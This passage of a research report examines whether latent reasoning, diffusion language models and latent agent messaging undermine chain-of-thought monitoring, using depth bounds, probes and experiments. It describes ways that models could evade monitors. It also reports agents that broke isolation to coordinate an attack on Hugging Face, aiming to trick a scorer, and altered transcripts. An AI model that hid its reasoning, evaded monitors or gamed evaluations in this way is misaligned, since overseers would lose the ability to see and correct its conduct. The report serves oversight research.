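| CODI: words decoded from its thoughts | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: a probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: a probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The probes read the latent states at the answer. On familiar problems, they did about as well for the latent models as for the one that wrote out its reasoning. The type of task made more difference to a monitor that read text. In mathematics, the model's answer disagreed with its last written calculation in 79% of the cases where it used the user's answer as a hint, but in only 4% of the others. On everyday questions, a model can find a plausible reason for almost any answer, so hint use was harder to detect from the text. When Ferreira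 and colleagues created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint-use cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

SIM-CoT trains each thought to match a written step, but this did not make the model easier to monitor. On everyday questions, its decoder produced the same empty phrase, beginning with "People", for every thought.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Their conclusion holds for hint use, but, as with Ouro, the evidence is weaker for long reasoning. The researchers also mention earlier findings that models can answer such everyday questions equally well without their thoughts. The experiment did not test whether a probe could detect a plan that took hundreds of thoughts to work out.

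The probes also had to learn from labelled examples of the behaviour. A language model with no such training scored about 0.88 on the written mathematics by reading it. Someone who reads a chain of thought can notice misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for, because of remarks like "Let's hack". A probe trained to detect hint use would not flag a model planning to copy its own weights.

### From small models to large ones

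All of this decoding and probing used small models. Ferreira and colleagues used one with 1 billion weights, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used none larger, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies how one thought affects another, used models with up to 4 billion.

The little evidence on how model size affects the readability of latent reasoning is mixed. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama, the share of COCONUT solutions they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points, while the share for CODI changed by no more than 8. COCONUT's drop may partly reflect poor training, since their Llama version scored about 10 points lower on GSM8K than an earlier replication.

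How these models were trained probably matters more than their size. COCONUT and CODI both start from written solutions and learn to solve problems without writing out the steps, so it is not surprising that their thoughts still contain the numbers from those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, as the full-bandwidth transformer does. Reinforcement learning could make the thoughts even less like written reasoning. If developers also trained a model against a probe for unwanted behaviour, the model might learn to hide the behaviour from the probe instead of stopping it.

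Better tools may help people read latent reasoning, including natural language autoencoders, which translate latent states into sentences. But the model's reasoning would not pass through those sentences, so they could be wrong without affecting the answer.

Whether large models will reason this way also depends on how much computing power it takes. In the discussion of Arike's post, nostalgebraist argued that a developer with enough computing power to add latent thoughts to a transformer could use it to build a bigger transformer instead. COCONUT has given developers little reason to choose latent thoughts over a bigger model. The full-bandwidth results are a better argument for latent feedback, because it adds almost no computation when the model runs and the gains appeared in ordinary tests of mathematics and programming. Arike replied that, among models of similar ability, developers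 should prefer the one that can do the least reasoning between written words. That advice is harder to follow if a model that does more of this hidden reasoning is cheaper to train to the same performance.

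## Diffusion language models

The designs described so far all generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models draft a whole block of text at once and revise it over several steps, much as image generators turn visual noise into a picture. Their main appeal to developers is speed. Google's DiffusionGemma, an open model from June 2026, finalizes about 20 tokens per forward pass. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives its speed as about 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on generates 204, or 303 with a technique for guessing several tokens ahead.

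DiffusionGemma is faster than Gemma 4, but its output is lower in quality. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scores 69.1% and Gemma 4 scores 88.3%. The launch post, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), recommends Gemma 4 wherever quality matters most and notes that the speed advantage shrinks on servers that handle many users at once.

A monitor of a diffusion language model has a finished text and the series of drafts behind it, rather than a single record that grows in order. Some of these models also pass unreadable numbers from one draft to the next.

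### Filling in the blanks

One of the first large diffusion models was LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained it by hiding a random share t of the tokens in a text behind masks and having the model predict them. If p is the probability the model gives to the right token, the loss for one text is

loss = −(1/t) × (sum of ln p over the masked tokens)

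Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from dominating the training. Because t ranges from 0 to 1, the model learns both to fill a single gap and to write a whole text from scratch.

To write, LLaDA starts with a row of masks. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and masks the rest again. To bring the masked share down from t to s, it masks s/t of its new predictions again. Here is a made-up sentence of nine words, written in three steps:

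| Point in the process | Still masked | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 6 of 9 | The □ □ □ was □ □ of □ |
| After step 2 | 3 of 9 | The train □ □ was late because of □ |
| After step 3 | 0 of 9 | The train to Leeds was late because of snow |

Attention runs in both directions, so a word at the end of a sentence can influence one at the beginning. But the model chooses the words within a step independently of each other. If "because of snow" and "thanks to snow" were equally likely, it could produce "thanks of snow" by choosing the first two words in the same step. Spreading the choices over several steps makes these mismatches less common.

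Diffusion may also help with planning. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) took the weights of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5 7B, and trained them further on masked text. The resulting model, Dream, scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5 on general knowledge but much higher on Sudoku (81.0 to 21.0) and trip planning (17.8 to 3.6). LLaDA also beat Qwen2.5 on the planning tasks. If this advantage holds in larger models, developers will have a reason besides speed to use diffusion, and planning is one of the activities that monitors most need to see.

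### When only words pass from draft to draft

In LLaDA and Dream, each step receives only the prompt and a draft made of tokens and masks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such a model has the opaque serial depth of a single step if people can read the drafts, because the count restarts at each draft. If the reference model wrote this way in 48 steps, its depth would still be about 5,160 if people could read the drafts, but 48 × 5,160 = 247,680 if they could not.

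Sheffield and colleagues count these drafts as readable because the models learned to produce them from human text. But a draft gives a monitor less information than a chain of thought does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable node is only a snapshot of part of a computation. An ordinary chain of thought often explains the computation too, because it sets out an argument in order. A diffusion model may lose that property even if its depth doesn't increase. After step 1 in the table, the draft contains "was" and "of" but doesn't show why the train was late. In a mathematics problem, the answer could appear in the first draft and the working in the fifth, although the finished text would read as if the working had led to the answer.

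A draft can also carry far more information than a single token. DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 262,144, so the tokens in one draft can hold up to 256 × 18 = 4,608 bits, compared with 18 for one written token. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will reason much less legibly than ordinary ones, especially after heavy reinforcement learning. They considered a stricter definition that would let a model produce only a few tokens per pass, allowing a sentence at a time but not 10,000 tokens. They left this limit out of the main definition because they don't expect it to matter at present. They also mention a possible drawback, that a very tight limit might encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into each token.

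Masked diffusion is less worrying than these objections suggest, for two reasons. *LLaDA-V* (2025) explains that words the model has already written stay unchanged and only masks can be revised. Every draft is therefore part of the finished text, so someone who reads only the finished text misses the order in which the words appeared but none of the words. The computation is also shorter. An ordinary model needs 256 passes in a row to write 256 tokens, so a diffusion model that does it in 48 has less sequential computation available for any kind of reasoning.

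### What DiffusionGemma passes along

Other diffusion models pass on numbers as well. In continuous diffusion, the drafts themselves are vectors, noisy versions of the vectors for real words. In latent-augmented diffusion, vectors travel alongside a text draft. DiffusionGemma belongs to the second group. It writes as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt once and stores the keys and values in its cache.
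2. It fills a block of 256 positions, called the canvas, with random tokens from its vocabulary. These take the place of LLaDA's masks.
3. In one forward pass, it works out the probabilities of all possible tokens at every position.
4. It accepts tokens at the positions where it is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
5. At every position, it also blends the vectors of all words in proportion to their probabilities. A small network processes these blends and adds them to the input of the next pass.
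6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until its predictions are confident and stop changing. This takes about 12 passes on average, and the limit is 48.
7. It adds the finished text to the cache and starts a new canvas.

The blends are like those in soft thinking, except that DiffusionGemma makes 256 of them at once. Each contains 2,816 numbers, so the blends total about 721,000 numbers per pass. They are the only record of the model's undecided guesses, because random tokens have replaced those guesses in the draft.

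The vectors reset to zero with each new canvas, so only text carries over. This caps the longest unwritten path at 48 denoising passes, however much the model writes. COCONUT and the full-bandwidth transformer have no such cap.

Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated depth bounds for DiffusionGemma and the ordinary Gemma 4 models at a text length of about 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Depth bound |
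|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable drafts and vectors | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable drafts and vectors, 48 passes | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma's bound is therefore either 1.1 or 28.6 times as high as that of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. With the usual 12 to 16 passes, the larger figure would fall to about a third of that. All the figures for the 26B models are also too high because the program counts a procedure that sorts tokens by expert and then undoes the sorting. This is why a model with 30 layers appears deeper than the 31B model with 60.

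Redwood's approximation avoids the sorting problem. It gives a depth of about 30 × 83 = 2,490 for one pass of the network, or roughly 30,000 for 12 passes and 120,000 for 48. These are new estimates and leave out some small operations. If DiffusionGemma's vectors are unreadable, its depth in typical use is somewhat less than twice that of the deepest open models that write out their reasoning in order, which have a depth of about 17,000.

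### Reading the vectors

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry any information that people could not read as words. They kept only the most probable words in each blend, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and ran the model on programming, mathematics and science tests. The model matched its original scores when they kept the top eight words at each position, and also when they kept every word with a probability of at least 3%, which is at most 33 words.

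A short list of words could still be a code, so they also compared the words in the blends with the finished text for 800 real user prompts. A word counted as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, the final token at its own position or one up to ten places away. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the words were explained even at the first steps. The vectors therefore consist mostly of guesses about the text the model is about to write.

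The result was less clear with the top eight words. Late in the process, the model is often almost certain of one word, and the other seven look like noise. Engels and colleagues say they cannot rule out that these words carry hidden reasoning. The 3% threshold avoids most of this problem because it removes the improbable words without lowering the scores.

The experiment has other limits. The remaining words kept their exact probabilities, so a few numbers still passed through at every position and could in principle carry information. The benchmark scores are averages, which can hide failures on particular tasks. Engels and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the restricted model has such failures, which would matter most for monitoring. The prompts used to classify the words were ordinary chatbot requests, which may need little reasoning between drafts.

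### Reasoning that does not run in order

Even if people can read every draft, they may not be able to work out how one led to the next. Engels and colleagues call the ability to work this out algorithmic transparency, and they studied it through examples.

In one example, a diffusion language model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. At step 3, the model split its probability between one-digit and two-digit answers, and its most likely two-digit answer was 12. At step 4, its most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the square roots of the two limits, and the answer changed to 8, which is correct. Someone who saw only the finished text would naturally assume that the model had added the reasoning after settling on an answer, although the reasoning had corrected the answer.

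The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has a similar example. Ordinary Gemma 4 begins with a wrong answer, −1, then works through the problem and corrects itself in writing. DiffusionGemma's leading guess goes from −1 to −15 to the correct −25. Its finished text shows only −25, and the wrong guesses remain only in the drafts.

A necessary reasoning step can disappear from the finished text in the same way. Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told the model to write "Gold" wherever a number would end in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms and then replaced it with "Gold". LLaDA could not do this because it cannot change a word once it has written it.

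The model can also hold several versions of a text at once. In the example with the square numbers, it briefly kept two versions of the whole sentence, shifted by one position because the answer could have one or two digits. Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, since a model could in principle compare several plans in the same way. They looked for cases where the versions clearly differed in meaning and found no convincing ones.

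*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured how closely DiffusionGemma follows left-to-right order by recording when it accepted each token in 600 texts. The measure was a correlation, with 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 for no order. It was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, facts and open questions, and about −0.04 for JSON, a format for structured data. On mathematics problems, the model accepted about 25 tokens at a time, so there is no recoverable order within each group. In 380 of the 600 texts, the model later withdrew at least one token it had accepted.

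The drafts can still reveal things that an ordinary chain of thought doesn't show. Engels and colleagues suggest that if the answer settles in the first step and the explanation takes ten more, the model probably used a shortcut and justified it afterwards. Asaria and colleagues found that the model's certainty when it accepted tokens helped predict whether its answers were right for mathematics problems, but not for factual questions. To use this information, a monitor would have to store and read the top words at every position of every draft, which would take considerably more resources.

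### Monitoring the finished text

Engels and colleagues also ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, giving the monitor only the finished reasoning and answer. The two models scored similarly. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought on every test, which normally makes a model harder to monitor, so the comparison may slightly understate how well monitoring works on diffusion models.

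The result rests on only six of the twelve published problem sets. These cover hints in science and mathematics questions, a user's opinion on a moral question, and which theorem a solution used. The six that dropped out include the tests of whether a model deliberately answers wrongly and whether it lies about having completed a task. The result is therefore evidence about whether a monitor can follow ordinary problem-solving, but not about deception.

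Most of the reasoning in these tests also spanned many canvases. DiffusionGemma carries only the finished text of earlier canvases into a new one, so at that scale it works much like an ordinary model, with steps of 256 tokens instead of one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring might work worse within a single canvas, and they propose tests in which the model has to finish its reasoning in fewer than 256 tokens. These tests would matter more if developers moved to larger canvases, which could hold a whole argument.

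### Would the vectors stay readable?

Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues still classify it as a high-depth model. They welcome this kind of interpretability work but doubt it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and predict it will become less effective as models grow.

The two groups are partly judging different things. Engels and colleagues examined one trained model, while Redwood's rules apply to a design before anyone has trained it. A design that lets vectors pass between drafts might produce a readable model in one training run and an unreadable one in the next. Engels and colleagues largely accept this, and attribute their result to particular choices in DiffusionGemma, above all the blending step, which pulls each vector towards the vectors of real words. They also warn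 that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors much harder to read.

DiffusionGemma has already had some reinforcement learning, but of a kind that probably helped. Google rewarded good answers while also training the model to finish in fewer passes. Tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and outputs became almost half as long. A model trained this way has to settle on words quickly, which leaves little room for long reasoning between drafts. A developer who wanted the highest scores might reward only correct answers and allow hundreds of passes. Methods for such training are developing quickly, and *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is one of several recent papers on them.

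The most useful experiment would therefore be to continue training DiffusionGemma with rewards for correct answers to hard problems, and to repeat the top-eight-words test at regular intervals during training. If the restricted model kept up with the full one and the words were still guesses at the final text, the evidence that people can read the vectors would be much stronger. If the restricted model's accuracy fell further behind, reasoning would be moving into the parts of the vectors that people can't read. Ordinary Gemma 4 should get the same training for comparison, because heavy reinforcement learning may make written reasoning less legible too.

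Testing Redwood's prediction about scale would require running the same tests on a family of diffusion models of different sizes, since the published results cover only one. It would also help to test how well the models solve problems without writing out a chain of thought. If a diffusion model could solve much harder problems than its ordinary counterpart while its finished text contained only the answer, it would have to be doing more of its reasoning between drafts. Engels and colleagues also suggest training a model to plan during the drafts and hide the plan from its finished text. If people reading the drafts could not find a plan they knew was there, they would have little reason to trust this method to reveal unknown plans in other models.

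A developer could also train a second version of DiffusionGemma that passes on only tokens. This looks feasible because Google's published recipe for adapting the model already sets the vectors to zero in half of its training examples. If the second version performed as well, developers could drop the vectors and meet Redwood's conditions without anyone having to decide whether the vectors were readable. People would still have to make sense of drafts that do not develop in order.

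## Agents with tools, memory and messages to other agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using other software. It can search the web, run programs, keep notes for later and exchange messages with other agents. Agents normally do all of this in text, so people can read more than the chain of thought alone. But developers can replace the text with latent states, which lets even ordinary transformers take part in a long computation that nobody can follow.

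### One task, step by step

The scaffold, the software that runs the model, repeats a loop. The model writes a request, such as a search or a command, in a fixed format. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context as text. The model then writes either another request or a final answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order 20 office chairs for no more than £3,000.

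| What happens | Record it leaves |
|---|---|
| The scaffold gives the model the instruction and a list of tools | The prompt |
| The model reasons and requests a search for office chairs | The chain of thought and the request |
| The scaffold runs the search and returns three offers: A at £130, B at £140 and C at £175 per chair | The result, and an entry in the search service's own log |
| The model requests 20 chairs from B | More reasoning and the request |
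| The scaffold places the order, which costs £2,800 | The confirmation, the seller's records and the payment |
| The model tells the user that the chairs are on their way | The answer |

These records show what the agent did and what data it received. The budget explains why it did not choose C, which cost £3,500. But nothing outside the chain of thought explains why it chose B, which cost £200 more than A. A may have had a long delivery time, or the model may favour B's maker. Even the chain of thought might omit the real reason, as it omitted the patient's sex in the thyroid experiment. If the agent considered asking for a discount and decided against it, the other records do not show that.

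Whatever its architecture, a model in this kind of scaffold has to write its requests as text. A COCONUT agent could compare the chairs in continuous thoughts, but it would still have to write the order. People could therefore still monitor actions after a switch to latent reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an AISI report based on interviews with 25 experts, calls action monitoring a floor for oversight that is not sufficient on its own. It works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, which buying slightly expensive chairs is not. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagree about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm when combined with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones.

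Watching a model's actions and reading its reasoning also support each other. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that a model could carefully plan innocent-looking actions if nobody read its reasoning. If nobody watched its actions, it could do something blatant that needs little planning.

### Notes and messages in text

When a long task fills the model's context, many agents write a summary and continue from it, which developers call compaction. Agents may also save notes for later sessions or send messages to other agents. Sheffield and colleagues count no extra depth for these summaries, notes and messages, because the text is an interpretable bottleneck. An agent built on the reference model could work for a month, write 200 summaries and consult 50 other agents, and its NLS depth would still be 5,160.

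They also leave out the computation that a tool call runs, so a program that the model writes can run for hours without adding depth. People may still find a long program hard to follow.

The summaries can still lose information that a monitor needs. If the chair agent's summary contained only "ordered from B", the next stretch of reasoning would start without the price comparison, and someone who read only the summary would not know that A was cheaper. The scaffold therefore has to keep the full text as well.

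Today's systems mostly use text to call tools, store memories and send messages to other agents. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents with tools and with each other, as text protocols. But Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store their memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions.

### Latent memory

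Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed an agent that can read latent states from a memory, process them and write the results back. Each round can build on all the earlier ones, so the model's number of layers, its width and the length of the text no longer limit the opaque serial depth. One could still calculate a bound from the number of times the agent has run or written to the memory, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

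Suppose the reference model saves its top vectors at the end of each session and receives them as input at the start of the next. After 1,000 sessions, the longest unwritten path is about 5.16 million steps, the same as after 1,000 continuous thoughts. The path grows with each new session, even though every session might look like ordinary written reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat less worrying than COCONUT because the loop is slower. They consider a definition that would ignore slow loops, such as those with one step per day or week. Their main definition counts these loops, since a model trained to store and retrieve information in a form people can't understand seems dangerous even if it does so slowly. I think counting them is better, because a plan to gain power could also develop over weeks.

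### Latent messages between agents

When one agent sends another a text message, the receiver gets none of the sender's latent states and has to process the words from the beginning. *KVMARK* (2026) contrasts this with a latent handover, in which the receiver takes over the sender's key-value cache and continues as if it had computed the cache itself. This works directly if both agents use the same model.

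Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, combined such handovers with continuous thoughts. In one version of their system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another:

1. The planner reads the question and produces up to 80 continuous thoughts. A fixed table of numbers converts each one into something closer to the model's usual inputs, so the method needs no training.
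2. The system copies the planner's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the critic's own.
3. The critic and the refiner do the same, and each passes on its cache.
4. The solver writes the answer in words.

Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single models and text-based agents, with 71% to 84% fewer written tokens and about four times the speed. The typical gain was much smaller. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) cites an average accuracy gain of 2.8% over text-based agents when the four agents work in sequence. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, LatentMAS gained 2.2 points with the smallest Qwen3 model, lost 0.3 with the middle one and gained 0.4 with the largest.

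Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that a different model can use, without changing either model. Accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than with text messages, and the system was 2.5 times as fast on average. In one test, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds, mostly because the first model had to write an 80-token message. The cache version, which wrote no message, took 445 milliseconds.

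Later work extends this to agents that have seen different information. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that when the receiver had not seen the sender's input, its method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, covers 18 main methods of latent communication, some of which send caches while others send vectors from a particular layer. It also includes Agent Memory, a system that stores caches for later use.

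The savings in time and tokens give developers a reason to adopt these methods, but the methods also create problems that text doesn't have. *KVMARK*, for example, adds a watermark to a cache so that the receiver can detect tampering in transit. The watermark could confirm that a message arrived intact, but it wouldn't show what the message meant.

### Do the agents use what they receive?

A better benchmark score doesn't prove that one agent has passed its reasoning to another. Cheng and colleagues tested for this transfer by giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question than the one it was answering. If the receiver relied on the sender's reasoning about the correct question, it should have done worse with this cache.

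On standard benchmarks, the cache's content hardly affected scores. With Qwen3 models, scores with the right cache and the wrong one were within 2.8 points of each other. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from a normal-looking cache, whatever it contained.

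The results were very different when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. The sender read four made-up facts, each linking one random seven-letter string to another, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them. With the cache made from those facts, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing would give. When it received the cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache, so it was clearly using the contents.

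KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, transferred just part of the information in this test. The published version of Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer of facts specific to the question, despite its better benchmark scores.

The test with private facts matters more for monitoring than the benchmarks do, because agents hiding something from a monitor would have private information to pass on. LatentMAS can carry that information without leaving a transcript that people can read. The benchmarks are less relevant because agents that can each solve a school mathematics problem alone have little information to exchange.

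### Why the depth figure can miss a hidden message

LatentMAS has a high opaque serial depth because of its continuous thoughts. If the reference model played all four roles and the first three produced 80 thoughts each, the longest path would be about 241 passes, or 1.24 million steps. But when agents share caches without continuous thoughts, the depth barely changes.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and writes "Nothing unusual" to another agent. The text carries a few dozen bits. If the second agent also receives the cache for those two words, it gets 983,040 numbers per token. The first agent computed those numbers with the whole file in its context, so they could contain details that the words leave out.

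The longest path does not grow, because information from layer 10 of the first agent enters layer 10 of the second and can only move up from there, as it does within a single text. But when loops of one model share a cache, results can return to a lower layer. The table applies the rule for separate agents to 1,000 handovers in the reference model, assuming the combined text still fits in its context.

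| What one agent passes to the next | Can people read it? | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | 5,160 |
| The cache from ordinary reading and writing | No | 5,160 |
| The top vector, used as input | No | About 5.16 million |

The first two rows have the same depth, but people can read the messages in only one of them. Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is therefore an incomplete measure. It asks companies to disclose separately whether their agents communicate in latent states, store shared memories as latent states, or receive parts of each other's caches.

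Sheffield and colleagues also suggest tracking the total computation by any group of models connected through something other than readable text. If 1,000 equally busy agents switched from text messages to shared caches, this measure would rise about a thousandfold. It also rises whenever models get larger, so it would mainly help detect very large jumps. They are especially concerned about models that already reason in latent states, because connecting them might take little extra work.

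### Weights that change during a task

Most models' weights stay fixed during use, but test-time training updates them, usually by training the model to predict the text in its context. This could help the model remember a long text without a large cache.

A weight update can also carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. Suppose the four-layer toy model computes 150 in its top layer and then writes only a dot. Backpropagation adjusts the weights in every layer, and the adjustments depend on what the top layer computed. When layer 1 processes the next token, its new weights could in principle contain some trace of the 150. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count these updates as opaque steps, but they say this is debatable.

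The case for an exemption is strongest for dynamic evaluation, a 2017 method that simply continues ordinary next-word training on the text. It adds no depth when the model only reads text from people or other models, but the calculated depth grows quickly if it also runs while the model writes its own reasoning. Even then, no error signal passes back through the updates, so nothing directly trains the model to use them as a memory for its reasoning. However, there should be weights that let a model pass itself detailed results through these updates, and it is hard to rule out in advance that training will produce them.

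The argument for an exemption fails for methods that train the model to make good use of its updates. One of these, TTT-E2E, adjusts the starting weights so that later updates improve the model's predictions. Error signals pass through the updates during this training, which rewards the model for storing whatever is useful in its weights, whether or not people can read it. Sheffield and colleagues would count such methods even under a more lenient definition, but they consider them much less dangerous than full latent reasoning unless the updates are very frequent.

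Researchers also disagree about where a task ends. Sheffield and colleagues do not count training between tasks, even if it continues after release, because they see it as something the company does to the model, not as part of the model's reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues list weight updates between sessions among the changes that could undermine oversight. An agent that learned from each day's work could behave differently the next day, with no written explanation of the change, while its NLS depth stayed the same.

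### What the Hugging Face investigators could read

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much people can learn about a large group of agents from text records. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

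Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They used a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of actions and unedited chains of thought. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could reconstruct how the agents divided up their work.

In their chains of thought, the agents most often said they joined the intrusion to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. From a list of actions alone, the intrusion might have looked like an attempt to steal the test answers.

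The investigators also used the two sets of records to check for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts included slightly over 90% of the activity on the message board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times.

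Text was still sometimes hard to understand. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense out of context, although other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

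If the agents had shared caches instead of messages, the investigators could still have studied the agents' actions and any reasoning they wrote down, but it would have been much harder to work out who had asked whom to do what.

Records also help only if someone looks at them in time. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running. OpenAI automatically reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, but the results arrive about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. With that delay, a review would come too late to stop the chair agent's order.

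### Who writes the log

METR found that the agents had altered parts of some transcripts, but the stored originals seem to have been safer. Greenblatt reports that the logs the agents could reach were not the source of the transcripts, and that the investigators never saw an agent successfully edit that source.

A scaffold's log therefore needs to come from software outside the model, on a system the agent can't change. In the chair example, the seller's confirmation is much stronger evidence that the model spent £2,800 than the model's own statement. Reports from a computer the agent controls are also weak evidence, since the agent may be able to influence them. The service that passes text to and from the model can record every token independently, and a separate system can record which requests reached the outside world.

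Such a log can prove what the model wrote, but not that the reasoning was honest or complete. It is also much harder to keep when agents exchange latent states instead of text. At 16 bits per number, the reference model's cache takes up about 2 megabytes per token, so a handover of 100,000 tokens would take up about 197 gigabytes, compared with less than a megabyte for the same tokens stored as text.

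Investigators might not need stored caches if they could regenerate them. In LatentMAS, the senders make no random choices, so running the same model on the same inputs should give nearly the same cache. But this requires access to the model. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident. If the agents had used latent messages, investigators would need that access just to recover the messages, and would still have to work out what they meant.

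## Building models so that their reasoning stays readable

Developers choose most of the features that let a model reason without writing its reasoning out as text. They could treat readability as a design requirement, like a limit on memory or response time, and assess what they would have to give up to meet it.

### Four constraints and their price

To keep long reasoning in words, a designer could adopt the four rules in this table. Most of the measurements come from small models.

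| Rule | What the developer gives up | Best measurement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the loops per token | Depth without extra weights | No fair comparison |
| Pass only written tokens from step to step | Intermediate results that the model need not spell out | 3 points on school mathematics, even with two-thirds more training compute |
| Send no error signals back through those tokens | Direct training of early steps by their effect on the answer | No loss on school mathematics (written reasoning 59.4%, CODI 56.0%) |
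| Keep memory and messages in text | Time spent writing and rereading | Messages sent as caches were 2.5 times as fast |

The effect of a loop limit is hard to measure because a developer can get the same depth by adding ordinary layers. The limit might then only increase the memory needed for weights. A limit on total depth would restrict developers more. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that greater depth made small-scale training 1.6 times as efficient, which gives a rough idea of the efficiency developers could lose under such a limit.

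Of the ways to keep reasoning readable, passing only tokens has the clearest drawback. An ordinary model, which does this, scored 3 points lower on GSM8K than the full-bandwidth transformer, which also passes a vector. The ordinary model had trained on 2.5 times as much text. Feedback makes training on the same text take 1.5 times as much computing power, so the ordinary model had used 2.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.67 times as much in total. However, the ordinary model did slightly better at programming, and both models had only about 1 billion weights.

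Stopping error signals at the tokens currently seems to reduce performance little. COCONUT, which passes error signals back through its continuous thoughts, beat written reasoning on the ProsQA logic puzzles but did worse on school mathematics. Its lead on the puzzles probably came from the staged training, because a model trained in the same stages without any continuous thoughts did almost as well. Keeping messages in text mainly makes the system slower. Sharing caches instead also brought small gains in accuracy, but Cheng and colleagues found that scores on standard benchmarks hardly depended on what the cache contained.

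The four rules also differ in how much they protect readability. Latent thoughts and latent memory let the unwritten path grow without limit, while a second loop with its own cache only doubles it. A developer who will not accept all four rules should therefore start with the two that require words between steps and text in memory. The rule on error signals doesn't shorten the unwritten path, but it helps the words keep their ordinary meaning.

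Some researchers want to restrict hidden computation more than an ordinary transformer does. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to end its forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. If the reference model stopped after 20 of its 60 layers, that pass would have a depth of about 20 × 86 = 1,720. Difficult tokens would still use all 60 layers, so the maximum depth would stay at 5,160, but fewer passes would have that much room for hidden reasoning.

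### Reinforcement learning may raise the price

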